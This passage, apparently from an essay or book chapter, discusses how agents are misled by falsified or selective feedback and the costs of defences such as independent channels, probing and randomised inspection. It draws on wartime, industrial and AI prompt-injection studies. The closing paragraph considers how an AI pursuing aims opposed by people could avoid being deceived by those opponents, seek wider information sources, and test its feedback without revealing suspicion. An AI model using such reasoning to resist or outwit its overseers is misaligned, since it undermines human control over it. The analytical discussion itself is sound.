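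True information can mislead agents too, as it misled the Germans in 1944. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about medical research and software flaws, and argues that a single well-chosen true statement can lead a model away from a correct answer. Checking each statement for accuracy would not stop this.

All these rates depend on which attacks researchers tried. In *Trust No Tool* (2026), rewriting the attacks to be less obvious led every serious defence to accept more of them. A low rate on a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how a defence would perform against an opponent who studies it and adapts.

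### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is a source of information that the opponent doesn't control. At Natanz, this could have been a simple speed gauge with no connection to the infected controllers. In China, it could have been inspectors who weighed grain themselves and did not answer to local officials. A power company can give some of its meters extra protection, and researchers building on Liu and colleagues' work calculated the minimum number it would need to protect.

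Independent channels cost money, and three gauges that report through one infected computer count as only one channel. The agent must also decide which channel to believe when their reports conflict. Wachtel had an independent channel but reportedly rejected it, so an opponent who builds enough trust in a false source can lead the agent to reject accurate feedback.

An agent can also test a source by acting and checking whether the feedback responds. In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli proposed using this method to detect replayed recordings. The controller adds small random pushes to its commands, which leave traces in live sensor readings but not in an old recording. As in dual control, the agent performs slightly worse in exchange for information. Suppose each push affects the next reading, but random noise in the readings is ten times as large as a typical push. The controller would need about 900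 readings to separate a live signal from a recording by three standard errors. With pushes three times as large, it would need only about 100 readings, but the pushes would add about 9% to the variance of the system instead of 1%.

A probe works only if the opponent can't fake the response. If the Germans had deliberately aimed some V-1s further west, they could have detected a replay of old reports, because the reported positions wouldn't have moved. But the British knew where the bombs fell, so they could have shifted every reported position by the same distance. The reports would then have moved west as expected while remaining wrong.

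Randomisation makes it harder for an opponent to prepare. Suppose a firm has ten warehouses and can inspect one a month. If the managers know the schedule, a dishonest one can borrow stock for the day of the visit. If the firm chooses at random each month, it has a 72% chance of visiting any given warehouse at least once in a year. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) applies a related idea to control systems by changing them in ways the opponent can't predict. False data that fit last week's $H$ may then conflict with this week's. But an unpredictable choice is often not the most efficient one. The firm may inspect an honest manager's warehouse three times while neglecting one it already suspects.

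Distrusting all feedback is easier but can do just as much damage. An agent that discounts every report corrects real errors too slowly, and one that checks every report may never finish its task. An opponent can benefit from either reaction without falsifying any more feedback.

An AI system that pursued an aim other people opposed would face the same difficulties. Its opponents could cut off its access to information, hold back results, or show it false ones to see how it reacted. Closed-loop replanning would help such a system much less than it would help a company whose customers and suppliers want it to succeed, and it would help less still if opponents controlled more of the system's feedback. A system that works only inside one company's network might get all its information from sources the company could alter, while one with access to public prices, news and many separate contacts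 would be much harder to deceive. A system could also test and cross-check its feedback, but unusual tests might reveal that it suspected deception.
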